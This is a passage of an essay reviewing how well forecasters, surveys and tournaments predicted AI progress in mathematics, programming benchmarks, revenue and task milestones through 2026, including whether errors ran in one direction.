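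Forecasts for the second year were better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH record rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of the forecast he had made a year before. The MMLU record was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH right this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Two benchmarks are too few to rank these groups with much confidence.

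The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
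| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But better language models helped with all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Once that link is taken into account, the chance of all four could be as high as 8.6% based on the experts' forecasts and 2.3% based on the superforecasters'. A chance of 8.6% would make the experts' miss bad luck or a modest error.

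The institute gives examples of the forecasters overestimating progress in climate technology, but none in AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount.

Forecasters knew about the Olympiad result by late summer 2025, but they still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from the institute's standing panel of experts on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Panellists who gave low probabilities argued that such problems need deep new concepts and can take a whole career, whereas an Olympiad problem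 takes a gifted teenager an afternoon. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

Researchers in the field were even further off. In the December 2024 round of the Expert Survey, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He also forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

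A question with a stricter threshold can stay unresolved after the same achievement. Metaculus's *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A proof released in September 2026 doesn't resolve the question until a journal publishes it, so nobody can yet say how far off the forecast was.

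### One year of programming, security and revenue

The best recent evidence for other domains comes from AI Digest, which asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly early in their careers and more convinced than most people that powerful AI was close. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

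| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
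| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The group's 80% ranges contained the result 77% of the time on average. By that measure, its forecasts were well calibrated, except those about revenue.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly an accident, because it averaged two groups of respondents whose errors offset each other. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

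Some results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Most of OSWorld's tasks were changed in July 2025, and Epoch raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the share of ranges in the OSWorld row may be out of date.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

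AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026. The subjects listed in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* include benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and AI's effect on the speed of research. Most of the questions can't be scored until the year is over.

### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra made a smaller set of forecasts covering five less familiar domains. In each domain, she named an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of August 13.

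| Domain | 80% task | Verdict | 20% task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not met |
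| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Her probabilities implied that AI would reach five of the ten by the end of December. By mid-August it had reached three, or five if both unclear cases are counted, so her forecasts were somewhat too cautious.

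The unclear cases show how hard it is to judge tasks without a scoring program. AI had proved more than a dozen open results by then, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper. She used two AI models to help her judge, and their answers differed on the birthday party. One answer was that an AI had probably organised one somewhere without anybody reporting it. Cotra also warns that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

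### Do the errors run one way?

Mathematics is the clearest case of forecasts erring in one direction. The two forecasts that came close, Steinhardt's for 2023 and AI Digest's for 2025, were made only a year ahead, and most or all of the forecasters had just seen a surprising jump.

Todd attributes the misses to treating equal point gains on a benchmark as equal progress, when moving from 2% to 4% can be as large an advance as moving from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds a few points a year to a low score will therefore predict far too little progress once the score starts to climb.

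This would also explain why forecasts about programming were wrong in both directions. On LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI's scores were still low, the panel's median forecast for 2026 was 14%, but Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. Expectations were too high for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already 72% once o3 appeared. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Forecasters seem to underestimate progress when scores are low and overestimate it when they are high, so the direction of an error may depend as much on the benchmark as on the domain.

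Software time horizons have also exceeded most forecasts. Todd reports that most of the panel expected the best system to reach three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and one did so in April. Within weeks of making her January forecast for software, Cotra thought it was much too conservative.

There is much less evidence that people expect AI to do physical tasks too early. Levermore's finding about robotics rests on a few tasks from a ten-year-old survey. The experts also expected self-driving on freeways about six years too early, and the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, though neither is AI. Newer forecasts can't be checked yet. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, for instance, the forecaster expects the driverless share of ride-hailing trips to stay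 below 7% in 2027, because companies must deal with new regulations in each city. Robots have also improved quickly since September 2026, so the old pattern may not continue.

Commercial use has grown faster than people expected. According to Todd, superforecasters on the panel thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's revenue rate is $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month. The scenario was too fast on a coding benchmark, however, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

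### Was the order right?

To test whether the researchers' 2016 forecasts captured which tasks AI would do first, Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random. The Brier score (lower is better) rose from 0.19 to 0.31, so the forecasts were clearly more accurate for the tasks they were made for. He tried only one shuffle, though, and it scored worse than the average shuffle would, which is about 0.27 based on the counts he published.

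A tougher comparison is to give all 32 tasks the researchers' average probability of about 29%, which would have scored about 0.215. Their separate forecasts did slightly better, at 0.19, or barely better, at the revised 0.21. The researchers knew something about the order in which tasks would be achieved, but their confidence in some wrong forecasts cancelled most of the benefit.

AI Digest's survey covers too few benchmarks to show how well people forecast AI by domain. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasters ranked the final scores correctly, except that they didn't predict Cybench would overtake SWE-bench Verified. But their predicted ranking was the same as the ranking at the start, so anyone who assumed no change would have done as well. Their ranking of which scores would grow most bears no relation to the actual ranking if gains are measured from the scores when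 the survey opened, but it is right except for the two smallest gains if they are measured from the scores after o3.

In Cotra's set, no harder task has clearly arrived before the easier one in its domain, but this is a weak test because some of the harder tasks nearly include the easier ones.

Questions made of several sub-tests could provide better evidence, because every part starts on the same day. A long-running Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a Turing test, a test of understanding pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT college entrance exam and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In March 2023, GPT-4 exceeded the required SAT score but scored 87.5% on pronouns, just below the required 90%. Even the SAT result is open to dispute, because GPT-4 may not have satisfied the question's limits on training data. Forecasters gave only one date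 for the whole set, which predicts when the last part would be passed, so they can't be scored on the order of the parts.

### Domain forecasts against a single date

None of these studies compares people who forecast by domain with people who gave one date for AI as a whole. The closest is the comparison with a uniform 29%, in which the separate forecasts had a small advantage at best.

On the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by 2025, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend algorithm. Most of those questions were not about AI, and many concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which assuming no change works well, though it would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark.

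People's timelines for AI as a whole are also a poor guide to how accurately they forecast individual domains. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast the research benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was likewise almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

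A fair comparison would ask the same people for both domain forecasts and a single date for AI overall, then wait to score them. This is difficult because domain forecasts for the next year or two can be scored long before most single dates. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 as the date when machines would do every task better than people, while their forecast for laundry came due around 2022.
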